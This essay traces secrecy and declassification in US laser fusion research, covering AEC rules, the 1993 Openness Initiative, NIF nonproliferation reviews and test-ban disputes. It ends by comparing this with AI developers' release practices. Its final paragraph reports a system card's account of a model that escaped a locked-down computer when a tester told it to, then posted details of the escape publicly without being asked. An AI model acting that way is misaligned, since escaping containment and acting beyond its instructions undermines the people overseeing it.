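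The AEC ordered KMS Fusion to stop work in October 1969, between the second bulletin and the third. The rule then in force was about four months old, and the AEC replaced it nine months later. This may help explain why Brueckner got such confusing answers from officials. The AEC had an excuse, because the field was moving quickly and a rule written in spring could easily miss what researchers were trying by autumn. But nobody could plan a research programme, let alone a company, around a rule that changed every few months.

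In May 1971 the *Final Report of the Laser Classification Panel*, by advisers to the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), recommended "gradual declassification" of the use of lasers for fusion. The AEC's staff noted that the commission already followed this approach in materials research. The first large release came a year later, and Science News published *Declassification Reveals Progress in Laser Fusion* on 20 May 1972.

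### Results that outsiders could not check

Livermore later built Nova, at the time the most powerful laser for fusion research. For years, Livermore's scientists reported their progress in general terms, but significant parts of their experiments and models stayed secret, according to Physics Today's *Veil of Secrecy is Lifted from Parts of Livermore's Laser Fusion Program* (1994). Officials withheld these parts because they might be relevant to weapons as well as energy.

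Some of the most important evidence came from nuclear tests rather than lasers. In March 1988 the Associated Press's *Researchers Reportedly Achieve Nuclear Fusion in Tiny Pellets* relayed a New York Times story based on anonymous scientists and officials. It said that about two years earlier, federal researchers had ignited small pellets of hydrogen with radiation from a nuclear explosion under the Nevada desert. The laboratories called this programme Halite and Centurion. If the account was right, researchers had shown that a small capsule could ignite, and the remaining problem was to build a strong enough laser.

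The government wanted to use this result in public without releasing it. In the National Research Council's *Second Review of the Department of Energy's Inertial Confinement Fusion Program* (1990), a committee wrote that the underground experiments had "shown qualitatively that the basic concept behind ICF is sound". Partly for this reason, it expected the next large laser to have a reasonable chance of ignition, and it urged the government to begin planning for a machine that might cost just under $400 million. The committee also endorsed detailed research plans from the laboratories, but printed only unclassified excerpts from them. Physicists without a clearance had no way to test the committee's conclusion.

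The committee called the relationship between ICF and nuclear weapons "real and substantial, although complex", and reported that a fifth of Nova's experiments in the 1989 financial year had concerned weapons physics. That was a reason for some secrecy, but most of the experiments had other purposes. The department loosened its secrecy rules in 1990. In 1992, ICF physicists wrote in Physics Today that significant parts of the work they described had become public only recently.

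### The 1992 study

In March 1990 the Energy Department ordered a study of its whole classification policy, the first since Congress rewrote the Atomic Energy Act in 1954. Four specialists consulted more than 200 people and finished in July 1992. They called ICF "the most contentious and resource-consuming classification issue" since the programme began. The department had carried out at least eight major reviews of ICF secrecy, four of them in the previous two years.

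The working group found that opinions depended largely on where people worked. ICF scientists wanted more openness because their laboratories no longer had a monopoly on the subject, they needed to work with universities and industry, and they wanted to hire and keep good people. Staff in the weapons programme generally resisted because they feared the information would help other countries get better weapons. The working group thought much of ICF was analogous to current weapons design but had little direct use in it. It also reported little agreement on how far the two overlapped or how much the overlap mattered. It suggested that panels of senior experts with no direct part in either programme should advise on large declassifications.

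This seems a better remedy than a ninth review of the same kind, because better technical information would not have changed either camp's incentives. Both camps knew the physics, but neither could be neutral. ICF scientists would gain from publishing, while weapons staff would bear some of the blame if a release went wrong and get little of the credit if it went well.

The group also listed what officials should weigh before keeping a fact secret. They should consider how much it would help an adversary, how much time and money another country would need to find it independently, and how far research abroad has got. They should also consider the benefits to the public, the penalty for American programmes, and the damage to the secrecy system's credibility if officials keep protecting facts that no longer need it.

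### The declassification of December 1993

On 7 December 1993 Hazel O'Leary, President Clinton's Secretary of Energy, announced the Openness Initiative. She disclosed that the government had kept about a fifth of its nuclear tests secret, and she released figures on plutonium production and most aspects of the design of the fuel capsules used in ICF experiments. The department said it released the ICF material because researchers in other countries were publishing their own work, which often duplicated earlier American results that the government had never made public.

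American scientists had felt this for some time. Fusion Power Associates, a group that promotes fusion energy, described their situation in a newsletter issue headed *Renewable Energy Groups Covet Fusion's Budget*. Japanese researchers had published details of their capsules for years, while Americans could not discuss the subject with foreigners, or even with American colleagues who lacked the right clearance. The department had several times forbidden its scientists to attend international conferences. The newsletter reported that the department's review had lasted more than three years. The department's classification officials had long been willing to relax the rules, but non-proliferation officials at the State Department resisted, and for the last year a staff member at the National Security Council had held up the change. Fusion Power Associates had an interest in openness, so its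 account of who was to blame is one side of the story.

The department claimed that 70% of ICF research had been secret until then and that 20% would remain so. Steve Dean, the president of Fusion Power Associates, called the first figure a "gross exaggeration" and thought the department was overstating how much it had released. It is unclear what such a percentage could measure, since most of a field's papers can be public while most of the facts a designer needs are secret.

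Officials kept some of the most sensitive work secret, including LASNEX, the computer code American scientists used to design capsules and compare them with theory, and the results of the underground explosions. They also kept back capsules meant to imitate weapons and research aimed specifically at weapons questions. In 1998, ten years after the story had reached the newspapers, the department released the underground results for capsules whose designs were already open.

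The release thus followed the difference between papers and codes fairly closely. Foreign laboratories had published capsule designs, so American secrecy about similar designs did little good. Secrecy about LASNEX was more useful, because the Americans had built it and a user could have calculated new results with it.

### The burden of proof

O'Leary asked the National Research Council for advice on reforming the whole system. In a 1995 report, its committee set out four principles. The department should guard narrow, sharply defined areas strictly and reduce or remove secrecy around less sensitive ones. It should presume that information is open and require anyone who wants to keep it secret to show why. It should classify information only if the damage to national security demonstrably outweighs both the public benefit of disclosure and the cost of preventing it. It should make its policies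 in the open, with a standing board of outside experts.

The second principle was the largest change. The Atomic Energy Act puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to publish. ICF scientists had to persuade several agencies, and one reluctant official could block the process by not acting. Under the committee's principle, a delay would count against an official who could not give a reason for secrecy. The committee could not change the Act, but the department adopted a milder form of the principle in its 1998 regulations on cases of significant doubt.

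The committee also explained why officials tend to keep too much secret. If an official releases a fact by mistake, the damage may be permanent, and people will know whom to blame. If an official wrongly keeps a fact secret, the harm is spread over scientists and citizens who may never learn that they lost anything. The committee recommended that the department consider openness when judging its employees' performance, to give them some reason to resist this pressure.

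A further review, under Albert Narath, a former director of Sandia National Laboratories, went through all the Department of Energy's classification guides. Its *Report of the Fundamental Classification Policy Review Group* (1997) sorted information by how an adversary could get it. An enemy has to steal or be told a military plan or a shipping date, because it exists only through somebody's decision, whereas any skilled researcher can find a fact of nature. Technical methods fall somewhere between the two, since there may be several ways to reach the same end, and a rival may miss one for years or find another quickly.

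This explains why duplication was so common in ICF. Much of what Livermore kept secret was about how matter behaves, which physicists in Osaka or Munich could also study, so classification could give the United States only a temporary lead. Narath's group concluded that officials who classify scientific facts have to keep watching the progress of outsiders, or they will end up guarding things that everybody in the field already knows. But the group did not recommend releasing everything that others might find, because some results come from experiments, such as nuclear explosions, that few countries can repeat.

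### The reversal

The department approved most of the group's recommendations, about 90% by Narath's later account. But by the time it did, the political mood had changed.

In 1995, under a separate programme, President Clinton ordered agencies to release most historically valuable documents more than 25 years old, whether or not anyone had reviewed them. The order exempted nuclear weapons information, but reviewers then found some of it in files that agencies had already released. In 1998 Congress suspended automatic declassification until the government had a plan to prevent such releases. In 1999 allegations emerged that China had stolen American warhead designs, and Congress then ordered the government to plan a second check of files that were already public.

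The Belfer Center's *Secrecy Versus Openness* records a workshop the centre held at Harvard in November 1999 on the effects. Steven Aftergood of FAS reported that the department had sent 47 of its reviewers to the National Archives to search 450 million pages. Congress had provided no money for the job, so the department took the staff from other declassification work. It had almost stopped processing freedom of information requests that needed a security review. O'Leary had renamed the Office of Classification the Office of Declassification, and in May 1999 Bill Richardson, by then Secretary of Energy, gave it a neutral name. Bryan Siebert, who ran the office, said that laboratory scientists were publishing fewer unclassified papers and that many were afraid of the new security rules.

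Several members of Congress blamed O'Leary, and one repeatedly accused her of leaking the design of a nuclear warhead to a news magazine. Aftergood traced the picture to an artist who had worked from public sources, and he pointed out that the second check concerned documents released under the president's order, not under O'Leary's programme. The critics had one real grievance, since a senior department official had reported that some of the material found in the released files was of special value to countries such as India and Pakistan. Narath conceded that the balance might have moved "a bit too far toward openness" after the Cold War, although he thought the response was heavy-handed.

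The ICF releases survived all this. Aftergood, reviewing Alex Wellerstein's history of nuclear secrecy in Secrecy News' *Nuclear Secrecy* (2021), wrote that nobody could have reversed O'Leary's disclosures. He considered her initiative the largest break in nuclear secrecy since the government published its first account of the atomic bomb in 1945, and thought Wellerstein had treated it too briefly. But he accepted Wellerstein's judgement that its lasting effect was limited, since O'Leary's successors behaved more like her predecessors. The facts she released stayed public even though the practice of releasing them depended on who was in charge.

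### Benefits and costs of the secrecy

The best argument for the secrecy is that it delayed other countries. The 1992 working group said that classification cannot prevent a determined country from building a bomb, but thought that a delay could give diplomacy time to work. It cited an estimate that spying on the wartime bomb project saved the Soviet Union at least two years. It also cited Bertrand Goldschmidt, a French nuclear scientist, who wrote that what The Progressive printed in 1979 would have saved France several years in the 1960s. If these estimates are even roughly right, secrecy can delay a country's weapons program by years.

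But they concern the weapons themselves, and it is harder to say what secrecy about ICF achieved. The 1993 announcement amounted to an admission that much of it no longer protected anything, because foreign scientists had found the same results. Some specialists at the Harvard workshop still worried about open ICF research. Matthew McKinzie of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group that followed nuclear weapons policy, argued that some data the United States had recently released through civilian ICF and astrophysics could help countries seeking weapons. Ray Kidder, the retired Livermore physicist, pointed out that German researchers had published computer codes from civilian ICF work that covered physics a weapons designer would need. Many participants agreed that information from civilian ICF was a problem, but several thought it was too late to do much about it.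 Nobody had a specific proposal for controlling research that had begun as civilian work, and American officials could not have classified a German code.

Releasing information can do harm even after others have published it. In the 1950s the AEC declassified the calutron, an early machine for enriching uranium. It thought no other country would want such an inefficient machine, and Danish scientists had already built one and described it at an open meeting. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had been enriching uranium with calutrons. Iraq might have done so without the American release, given the Danish account. Still, the working group concluded that officials should release outdated information only if they can no longer protect it or have a compelling reason to release it. Narath's group added that information some adversaries already have may still be worth keeping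 from others.

The 1993 ICF release meets this stricter test reasonably well. Capsule designs were already in foreign journals, and there was good reason to release the American ones, because ICF might become a source of energy and its scientists needed to talk to others in the field. No participant in the 1999 workshop could name anything released under the Openness Initiative that had directly helped a country towards nuclear weapons. That is some evidence that the releases were safe, but only six years had passed, and a country that had benefited would not have announced it.

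The drawbacks of secrecy are easier to document, though not to measure. The National Research Council committee reported that the Department of Energy's classification system directly cost nearly $100 million a year, and guessed that the indirect costs were several times larger. Outside nuclear research, the 1992 working group reported that the Air Force saved about $80 million a year when it stopped treating space shuttle flights with military research payloads as secret. In ICF the main harm was probably to science. Foreign groups spent years repeating American work, and American scientists could not correct them, learn from them or take credit for being first. The public also had to take the government's word for the results it was using to justify a large new laser.

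Much of this harm came from the time it took to move the line. Officials reviewed ICF repeatedly while Japanese researchers kept publishing, and their decision, which rested largely on foreign duplication, came years after that duplication had begun. Slow review could also undermine secrecy. In the early 1970s the physicist John Holdren wrote an article warning that ICF research might spread weapons knowledge, hoping that public discussion would lead to better controls. The security review took years, and by the time he could publish, some of the information that worried him was already public.

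## Safeguards that do not depend on secrecy

The US government used safeguards besides secrecy for the National Ignition Facility (NIF). It publicly assessed the risk before building the laser and asked outside scientists to review the programme. It explained how it interpreted the treaties on nuclear weapons and nuclear testing, and it controlled who could use the laser, the computer codes and the equipment.

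### The 1995 study

In 1994 O'Leary was deciding whether to go ahead with NIF. Opponents called the laser a form of surrogate testing that no other country had the technology to match, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Livermore's Hope for Giant Laser Ignites Protests*. Two California congressmen withdrew their support. Pete Stark thought the laser cost too much and would send the wrong message to the world. Ronald Dellums, who chaired the House Armed Services Committee, wrote to O'Leary that the issues needed far more research. In July O'Leary told her staff to answer a long list of questions about the uses of the laser and its implications for the spread of nuclear weapons.

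This is probably how the Department of Energy's *The National Ignition Facility (NIF) and the issue of nonproliferation* came about. In its summary the department mentions only a congressman's request to settle whether NIF would help or hinder American efforts against proliferation. The department's arms control office, rather than its weapons programme, sponsored the study. It released a draft on 23 August 1995, took comments from the public and outside reviewers, and completed the final version that December.

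The department found that the technical concerns were "manageable and can be made acceptable", and that NIF could help arms control, because laboratory research was part of what allowed the United States to give up nuclear testing. Its reassurance about the technical concerns rested mostly on the claim that NIF's data would be of little use to a country with no data from nuclear tests. Two Princeton physicists, Goldston and Glaser, noted how much depended on this claim in *Inertial Confinement Fusion R&D and Nuclear Proliferation* (2011). The department's own study listed three kinds of physics data that a country would need to move on to more advanced weapons, and NIF could supply some of each.

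No law seems to have required the department to do any of this. It also had to write an environmental impact statement, and some members of the public asked it to consider in that statement whether ICF would spread nuclear weapons. The department replied, in the Department of Energy's *Stewardship--Contained Firing Facility*, that the question was beyond the scope of the statement because "Knowledge does not, in itself, have environmental impacts". That may be a fair reading of an environmental law, but it means that without pressure from Congress there might have been no public assessment of proliferation.

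The department also said in those replies that it foresaw no NIF experiments with plutonium and that any would need further safety and environmental analysis first. By 2005 it was planning such experiments. Goldston and Glaser report that it rechecked the 1995 findings and decided that nothing in them had to change. The department therefore kept its promise of a second look, but it was reviewing experiments that it wanted to do.

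### The objections

The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), which opposed the laser, was among those who commented on the draft. Its *Comments on The National Ignition Facility (NIF) and the Issue of Nonproliferation* raised seven objections. The government's answers are spread across the final study, the replies on the environmental statement and its later account of the test ban treaty.

NRDC first objected that the department had written as if ignition were assured, although nobody yet knew whether uneven heating of the capsule would prevent it. The department replied that its advisory committee saw a high probability of ignition, and that many weapons experiments did not need ignition anyway. NRDC was right to doubt the forecast, as ignition took until December 2022. But if the department's weapons scientists could learn a good deal from a laser that never achieved ignition, so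 could weapons scientists in other countries.

NRDC also accused the department of leaving out one purpose of the stockpile stewardship programme, which was to let the United States resume developing and testing weapons within a set number of years. It asked how long the country meant to keep that option open, and how much longer a return would take without NIF. The department answered publicly that NIF would help keep existing warheads safe and reliable. But in *Article I*, part of the government's analysis of the test ban treaty, officials acknowledged that the United States had opposed a ban on preparing for tests, partly because such a ban might interfere with the ability to resume them. NRDC had the facts right, although the government described this ability as a safeguard in case it ever withdrew from the treaty.

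In the draft, the department had written that the United States could not confidently put a new warhead design into service without testing it. NRDC replied that this was a policy, and that policies change. It understood that France was using its last series of tests to prepare a new warhead that it could then deploy without further testing. This raised the question of how anyone would know that French experiments on NIF, or on a French laser built with American help, served only to maintain old weapons. The department had suggested in the draft that the United States could encourage other nuclear powers to prevent such uses. In its later replies, it pointed out that the United States had stopped developing new designs, but this did not address other countries or future US policy. Pacific Fusion's private plant in New Mexico may now help to design new warheads.

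NRDC's strongest objection concerned Japan, which has no nuclear weapons but has a large fusion programme. The department had implied that ICF would be useful only to a country that had already built simple fission bombs. NRDC called this an error, because a government could run an ambitious ICF programme with the undeclared aim of being able to design thermonuclear weapons quickly if it ever wanted them. The United States was using NIF to preserve that kind of expertise. The department's final study maintained that a country that did not test would probably be unable to develop a highly deliverable thermonuclear weapon. That is a good answer to the fear of a secret arsenal, but it does not address a country that only wants to shorten the time it would need to build thermonuclear weapons.

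The department had proposed to screen foreign collaborators. NRDC doubted that screening would help if the collaborator was a friendly government with plans of its own, and asked what the policy would be for scientists from Japan, Israel, India and Pakistan. The department based its position on Article IV of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in which the countries with nuclear weapons promise the rest the "fullest possible exchange" of peaceful nuclear science. Countries without the bomb had insisted on this promise because they feared falling behind.

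NRDC replied with Article I of the same treaty, which forbids nuclear powers to help other countries acquire nuclear weapons. This raised the question of whether the United States was helping a country that joined in ICF research to keep a weapons option open. The department had estimated that foreigners could take part in about 80% of NIF's experiments because these were peaceful. NRDC thought the figure measured only how much of the programme the department had declassified. In its view, whether an experiment was peaceful depended on the intentions of the people doing it, so declassifying the other 20% would not make those experiments peaceful. This argument is hard to refute but also hard to act on, since officials can check whether a fact is classified much more easily than they can check a visitor's motives.

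The last objection was about the test ban, which diplomats were still negotiating. The department had written that no country had ever objected to the American view that laser fusion was permissible. NRDC pointed out that India had objected two months earlier, by proposing a text that would have banned any release of nuclear energy from compressed fusion fuel. NRDC preferred different wording, which would have banned compressing nuclear material with chemical explosives or propellants and would not have affected NIF.

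### What counts as a nuclear explosion

The American view goes back to a statement at an NPT conference in 1975. Countries without nuclear weapons promise in the treaty not to acquire nuclear explosive devices, and the United States declared that laser fusion did not count as one. The statement covered reactions in millimetre-sized pellets, set off by lasers or particle beams inside a vessel that contains the energy without being destroyed. Nobody at the conference objected.

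The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 forbids every "nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion" but does not define an explosion. The American negotiators decided at the outset that a definition was unnecessary and would probably cause trouble. According to *Article I*, all the negotiating parties understood that the United States would continue with inertial confinement fusion, because in August 1995 President Clinton had announced a continuing programme of laboratory work. Jones and von Hippel (1998), in *The question of pure fusion explosions under the CTBT*, found wide acceptance that the treaty permits fusion driven by lasers or particle beams, but they thought the status of fusion driven by other means was unclear.

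The Institute for Energy and Environmental Research, a non-profit group, disagreed about the lasers too, arguing in *Dangerous Thermonuclear Quest* (1998) that NIF and the similar Laser Mégajoule in France appeared to be illegal under the treaty. The negotiators had meant to ban fission explosions equal to even a few pounds of TNT, so the institute saw no technical reason to exempt fusion explosions of the same size. NIF has since reached roughly that size. Its record shot of April 2025 released 8.6 megajoules, about as much energy as two kilograms (four and a half pounds) of TNT.

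The treaty, however, is meant to stop countries from testing weapons, and no one can deliver a laser the size of a stadium as a bomb. One of the institute's own researchers accepted that lasers "cannot be miniaturized into deliverable weapons", although he thought NIF could help design the fuel for other devices. The American reading is also practical for officials to apply, since it is easier to see whether a vessel survived a shot than to agree on the smallest release of energy that counts as an explosion.

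John Burroughs of the Lawyers Committee on Nuclear Policy argues against the American view that the test ban permits ignition experiments. In *Nuclear Fusion "Breakthrough"?* (2023), he says there is no question that ignition is a nuclear explosion. He adds that the 1975 statement concerned the possession of devices, while the test ban concerns explosions, so an exemption from one treaty does not carry over to the other. But he concedes that critics are "not in a strong position" to claim an indisputable violation. The negotiating record is confidential and may show that other countries accepted the American view.

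A review conference or an advisory opinion from the International Court of Justice could settle the matter. Nobody has called a review conference, because the treaty is not in force. According to the Arms Control Association, 44 named countries must ratify it first. The American reading therefore stands mainly because no court or conference has had the chance to rule on it. It carries less weight than a legal judgement, but it has lasted for half a century, including through the first ignition.

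The gap that Jones and von Hippel noticed now matters more. The 1975 statement mentions lasers and particle beams, but Pacific Fusion's machine uses pulses of electricity. The National Research Council's *Assessment of Inertial Confinement Fusion Targets* (2013) noted that the status of pulsed-power experiments under the NPT was still unclear. This uncertainty makes little difference to a company in the United States, which the NPT allows to have nuclear weapons, but it could matter a great deal to a company with the same design in Germany or Japan.

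Some critics rely on another part of the NPT, Article VI, which commits members to negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament. Veiluva, Burroughs and colleagues (1995), in *Laboratory Testing in a Test Ban/Non-Proliferation Regime*, argued that laboratory weapons experiments threatened compliance with Article VI. By 2023 Burroughs was arguing that a programme designed to maintain an arsenal for many decades was contrary to the "spirit and the thrust" of the treaty. But that argument is an objection to keeping the arsenal, and it would also apply if the government maintained its warheads without a laser.

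### Reviewers with clearances

Outside review was supposed to give the public some assurance about work it could not see. When people questioned the need for NIF, the department listed the independent groups that had endorsed it, including the National Academy of Sciences and JASON, a group of academic defence advisers. In *Ask Few Questions, Get Few Answers*, a critique commissioned by a local group that opposed the laser, Mello (1995) disputed JASON's independence, noting that its chairman, Sidney Drell, worked at a laboratory that received about $180 million a year from the department. Mello thought it more important that the department had not asked JASON which projects were necessary or worth the money. He also reported that when someone asked Drell for the data behind his view that NIF would not compromise American commitments under Article VI, Drell said the group had relied on judgement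 and intuition.

The dispute over the Academy's review went to court. In May 1996 the department agreed to pay the Academy $335,700 for a committee to judge, among other things, whether NIF was scientifically and technically ready. The Academy chose fifteen scientists and excluded anyone with money from the department's ICF programme, though some members seem to have had consulting contracts or other ties with Livermore. The committee met six times that autumn. It let members of the public speak, but most of its briefings were secret and fewer than 30% of its meetings were open.

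A federal law of 1972 requires committees that advise the government to have balanced membership and to meet in public unless there is a good reason not to. The Academy had assumed that the law did not apply to its committees. In January 1997 an appeals court ruled in another case that it did, and in February NRDC and two local groups sued. On 5 March a judge forbade the department, which had paid for the review, to use the committee's work in any way. He refused to stop the Academy from publishing it, because the committee's members had a right to free speech. The department announced on 11 March that it would build NIF, and the report came out on 20 March.

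The department asked the judge to reconsider because, according to Hardin in *DoE Counters Fusion Facility Injunction*, it wanted to act on the committee's suggestions for improving the laser. The committee had found no fatal flaw in NIF but thought that nearly every part of the programme still fell short of what ignition needed. The plaintiffs' lawyer, Howard Crystal, answered that the department could not claim both that it needed the report and that it had already decided without it. The judge kept the ban and extended it to the laboratories and contractors.

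An appeals court reversed this in July 1998. Henderson (1998), in *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Pena*, wrote for the court that she had serious doubts whether a ban on using the report repaired any harm the plaintiffs had suffered. The court sent the case back so that they could gather evidence and seek a different remedy. The plaintiffs had called the ban the most draconian remedy available, and admitted that they might in the end want only access to the committee's materials. Access seems the better remedy, because it would have let outsiders judge whether the advice was good, while a ban on using good advice harms the project without informing anybody.

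It is less clear that the case changed how reviews worked. Physics Today's *National Research Council Studies Operate Under New Openness Rules* described the Council as carrying on almost as though nothing had happened. The D.C. Circuit (2004) later considered whether the same law covered another NIF review committee, which the department had set up in 2001. Livermore's managers had identified large cost problems with the laser in March 1999, but the Secretary of Energy did not hear of them until August. *The National Ignition Facility* (Rowberg, 2001), a report for Congress, lists several reviews that followed, which put most of the blame on poor management. The General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, still complained in 2001 that the department had no external, independent review of the project and did not plan one.

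The 2013 panel was a better model. The department had asked the National Research Council whether ICF could generate electricity, and wanted an unclassified answer, but some of the evidence was secret. The Council therefore appointed an ordinary committee and a separate panel of seven people who could see the secret material. According to the preface, the panel put all its conclusions and recommendations in the public report and confined the supporting classified material to three appendices. It also sent the draft to outside readers, including Frank von Hippel, who had written on fusion and the test ban, and Arjun Makhijani, the main author of the paper that had called NIF illegal. These readers did not have to endorse the conclusions and did not see the final draft.

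Readers still have to trust the panel on the secret evidence, as they did in 1990, when a Council committee cited secret underground experiments in support of a new laser. But the public can see every conclusion that the evidence is meant to support, and known critics had a chance to object. The panel was not fully independent, since one member worked at Livermore and another at the University of Rochester, though it would be difficult to find seven experts on fuel capsules who had never worked for an organization that made them. The department had also ruled out recommendations about particular facilities, so the panel could say which kinds of machine were risky but not what anyone should do about NIF.

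### Who may use the laser, and who may use the codes

From the beginning the department planned to do both open and secret work on the same machine. In its replies to the public it wrote that the recent declassification had let American scientists plan open experiments in subjects such as astrophysics, and that scientists abroad were also interested. Foreigners would have to pass screening and could not take part in the programme's classified experiments.

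The codes need stricter rules, because a user can take a copy away. Parts of some codes were still secret in 2013, but the panel expected open physics codes to improve until keeping the physics secret achieved little. It thought officials would then classify a code according to whether it had a direct use in weapons or had been adjusted to match real nuclear tests. This protects what outsiders cannot reproduce, since a university can write its own equations but cannot run nuclear tests.

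Controlling equipment raises other difficulties. A commercial fusion plant might use lasers that are subject to export controls, and the panel thought this could be very troublesome for the business. It also warned that refusing to share technology might push some countries into secret programmes or out of the NPT. France has tried a rule based on design instead. According to Goldston and Glaser, its atomic energy agency said it would pursue fusion energy only with lasers that strike the capsule directly, not with X-rays, a method closer to weapons physics. The 2013 panel agreed that the direct method raised fewer concerns. But Goldston and Glaser doubt that the rule is enough, because the owner of a laser built for one kind of target can use it on the other.

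### Cost as a barrier

The price of NIF has probably been one of the most effective safeguards, though nobody chose it for that purpose. The laser cost about $3.5 billion and took a laboratory with decades of experience to build. Heinrichs notes that it is still the only facility to have achieved ignition, although China is building machines of its own. A barrier of this kind needs no inspectors or censors, and it does not hinder astronomers who want to publish. It favours rich countries, which is partly why others might resent it.

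This barrier can fall without anyone deciding to remove it. Goldston and Glaser argue that a worldwide effort on fusion energy would make the machines cheaper, and that many countries could then produce for themselves the data that the United States classifies. Those countries might not guard it as carefully as the United States does. France published details of how to separate plutonium in the 1950s, and designs for uranium centrifuges leaked from the Netherlands and Germany in the 1970s and 1980s. Computers have also become far cheaper, and India, Pakistan and North Korea have all tested weapons since 1995, so the department can no longer safely assume that a proliferator would have no test data. Goldston and Glaser suggest that, with better fusion data, such a country might need fewer tests and face less political damage. They say they could not measure this risk, and ask for a new public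 review with intelligence officials and independent experts.

The 2013 panel was less worried. It agreed that foreign experiments and simulations would probably overtake current American ones, but insisted that knowing the physics is different from knowing how to design a weapon. It judged that no fusion machine could replace what a country learns from nuclear tests. It also thought a research machine was riskier than a power plant, because scientists build it to investigate many questions and fill it with instruments, while a power plant does one thing repeatedly.

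By this reasoning, private companies weaken the barrier most when their machines resemble laboratories. Pacific Fusion's test machine is like NIF in this respect, and much cheaper. But it is a large building at a known address, so it is easier to monitor than a computer code. The greater risk may be that the company and its competitors show others how to do the same thing for less money.

Fusion power plants raise a different concern, because an operator could in principle use a reactor's neutrons to make material for weapons. The 2013 panel thought a fusion plant less of a concern than an ordinary nuclear reactor, provided it is inspected. It suggested that countries without nuclear weapons might have to accept the safeguards of the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors already check that ordinary reactors serve peaceful purposes. A fusion plant exempt from inspection could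 increase the risk in a region with no other nuclear facilities.

A study published in June 2026 by Patrick Huber of Virginia Tech, with Goldston and Glaser, proposes a way to do such inspections. *Fusion Power's Newest Problem Is People Secretly Making Nukes* (Phelan, 2026) reports that they simulated a large fusion plant and calculated what an antineutrino detector outside it would pick up. Antineutrinos pass through almost anything, so an operator cannot shield them. The researchers found that a detector weighing about a tonne, 25 metres from the centre of the reactor, would reveal covert production. Inspectors would not need to interfere with the plant and might not need to enter the site. The researchers acknowledge that both the problem and the detector are a long way off, and that they still have to study a wider range of plant designs. Inspectors would also need a legal right to put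 the detector there, and in 2013 the panel found that the treaties on nuclear weapons did not yet clearly apply to inertial fusion plants.

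## What AI developers publish and what they withhold

Officials decided fact by fact what to keep secret in inertial confinement fusion research. Under the 1990 rules, a laboratory could publish the total energy released by certain capsules but had to keep their design secret. AI developers also publish some parts of their results and withhold others, but they have had no classification guide for deciding which. Until late 2026, each company mostly decided for itself, and its decisions changed as models improved and competition grew.

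### The parts of a release

"Publishing" an AI result can mean at least six things. A developer can announce that the result exists, report how large it is, explain the method, release the model's weights, let people use the model, or publish its safety tests. It can do almost any of these without the others.

The most limited kind of publication states only that something exists. In December 2026 the US government announced that AI companies had discovered weaknesses in some of the cryptography now in use, but it named neither the cryptography nor the method. Rivals can still learn from such an announcement that the search is worth the effort. The National Research Council's committee made a similar disclosure in 1990 when it cited the secret underground experiments.

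A developer can also report the size of an advance, as OpenAI did in November 2026 when it published a record of how well its models predict text. It can do this without publishing the method. On 30 November Anthropic published papers on lattice cryptography, a branch of mathematics behind some newer encryption standards, and outside cryptographers could check the argument.

Weights are the numbers a model learns in training. Someone who has them can run the model on their own computers, alter it and remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot take the weights back. Like the weapons laboratories' computer codes, weights let a user produce new results. OpenAI's language model GPT-2 is the standard example of withheld weights.

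Developers can instead run a model on their own machines and let people send it requests. They can then watch for misuse, refuse some requests and cut off users. In April 2026, Anthropic gave only selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, but it published the model's safety tests.

If a company withholds a discovery but sells access to the model that made it, a customer may ask the model to make the discovery again. The company then has to restrict the model as well as the paper. Fusion officials never had this problem with journal articles.

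### GPT-2 and the staged release

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019. The largest version had 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up the weights, and had learned to predict the next word by training on about eight million web pages. OpenAI published a paper on the model, its test scores and samples of its writing. It held back the full model, the training data and the training code, and released only a version less than a tenth the size. It was concerned that people would use the full model to write fake news, impersonate others or automate spam.

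OpenAI called the staged release an experiment and admitted it was not sure the decision was right. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model on 5 November, and gave outside researchers early access to study misuse. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of text from models of different sizes on a ten-point scale. The full model scored 6.91, against 6.72 for the version about half its size and 6.07 for the one below that, so the last increase in size made the text only slightly more credible. OpenAI also said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

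Many researchers thought OpenAI had exaggerated the danger, and complained that academics could not test the model without access to it. The policy was also easy to get around. In August 2019 Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two young researchers from Brown University, released their own copy of the full-size model, which they had built from OpenAI's published description using roughly $50,000 worth of cloud computing.

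OpenAI had disclosed most of the method and withheld the weights, which others could recreate at modest cost. A copy appeared about six months later. Nobody knows whether an immediate release would have done any harm, so the value of the delay is hard to judge. It did give the researchers a chance to look for misuse before the full model was available, which a developer gives up by releasing everything on the first day.

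OpenAI later withheld more. From 2020 it sold access to its larger models without releasing the weights. When it launched GPT-4 in March 2023, it also left the model's size, hardware, training data and training method out of the technical report, citing both competition and safety. Outsiders cannot tell how much each reason influenced the decision. The same question arose when the AEC restricted KMS Fusion, which competed with the AEC's own laboratories.

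### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic finished testing Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that it decided not to offer to the public. The company's staff found the model unusually good at identifying flaws in software and writing programs to exploit them. Anthropic reported thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

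Anthropic set up Project Glasswing to give chosen users access to a model it had not released to everyone, an arrangement known as restricted access. Companies such as Apple, Google and Microsoft, and about 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software, could use the model to find and repair flaws in their own systems. Anthropic hoped they would fix many of these flaws before anyone else had an equally capable model.

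Anthropic combined this with coordinated disclosure, the practice of telling those who can fix a flaw before telling the public. It described in detail some flaws that the maintainers had already fixed, including one in the operating system OpenBSD that had gone unnoticed for 27 years. For some unfixed flaws, it published only a hash, a short string of characters computed from a document. Readers can't reconstruct the document from the hash, but once Anthropic releases the document, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that the company already had the same text when it published the hash.

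Publishing a hash of a document lets a developer prove that it had a result by a certain date without disclosing the result. The AEC could have used something like this in 1969, when it could not show in public that Livermore had thought of laser fusion before Keith Brueckner. Readers still can't check whether the result is correct until the developer releases the document.

A developer can publish detailed safety tests of a model that it withholds. Anthropic released a system card, a report on a model's abilities and behaviour, of more than 200 pages for one such model. It included an unflattering episode in which a tester told an early version to try to escape from a locked-down computer. The model succeeded, then posted details of its escape on obscure public websites, which nobody had asked it to do.

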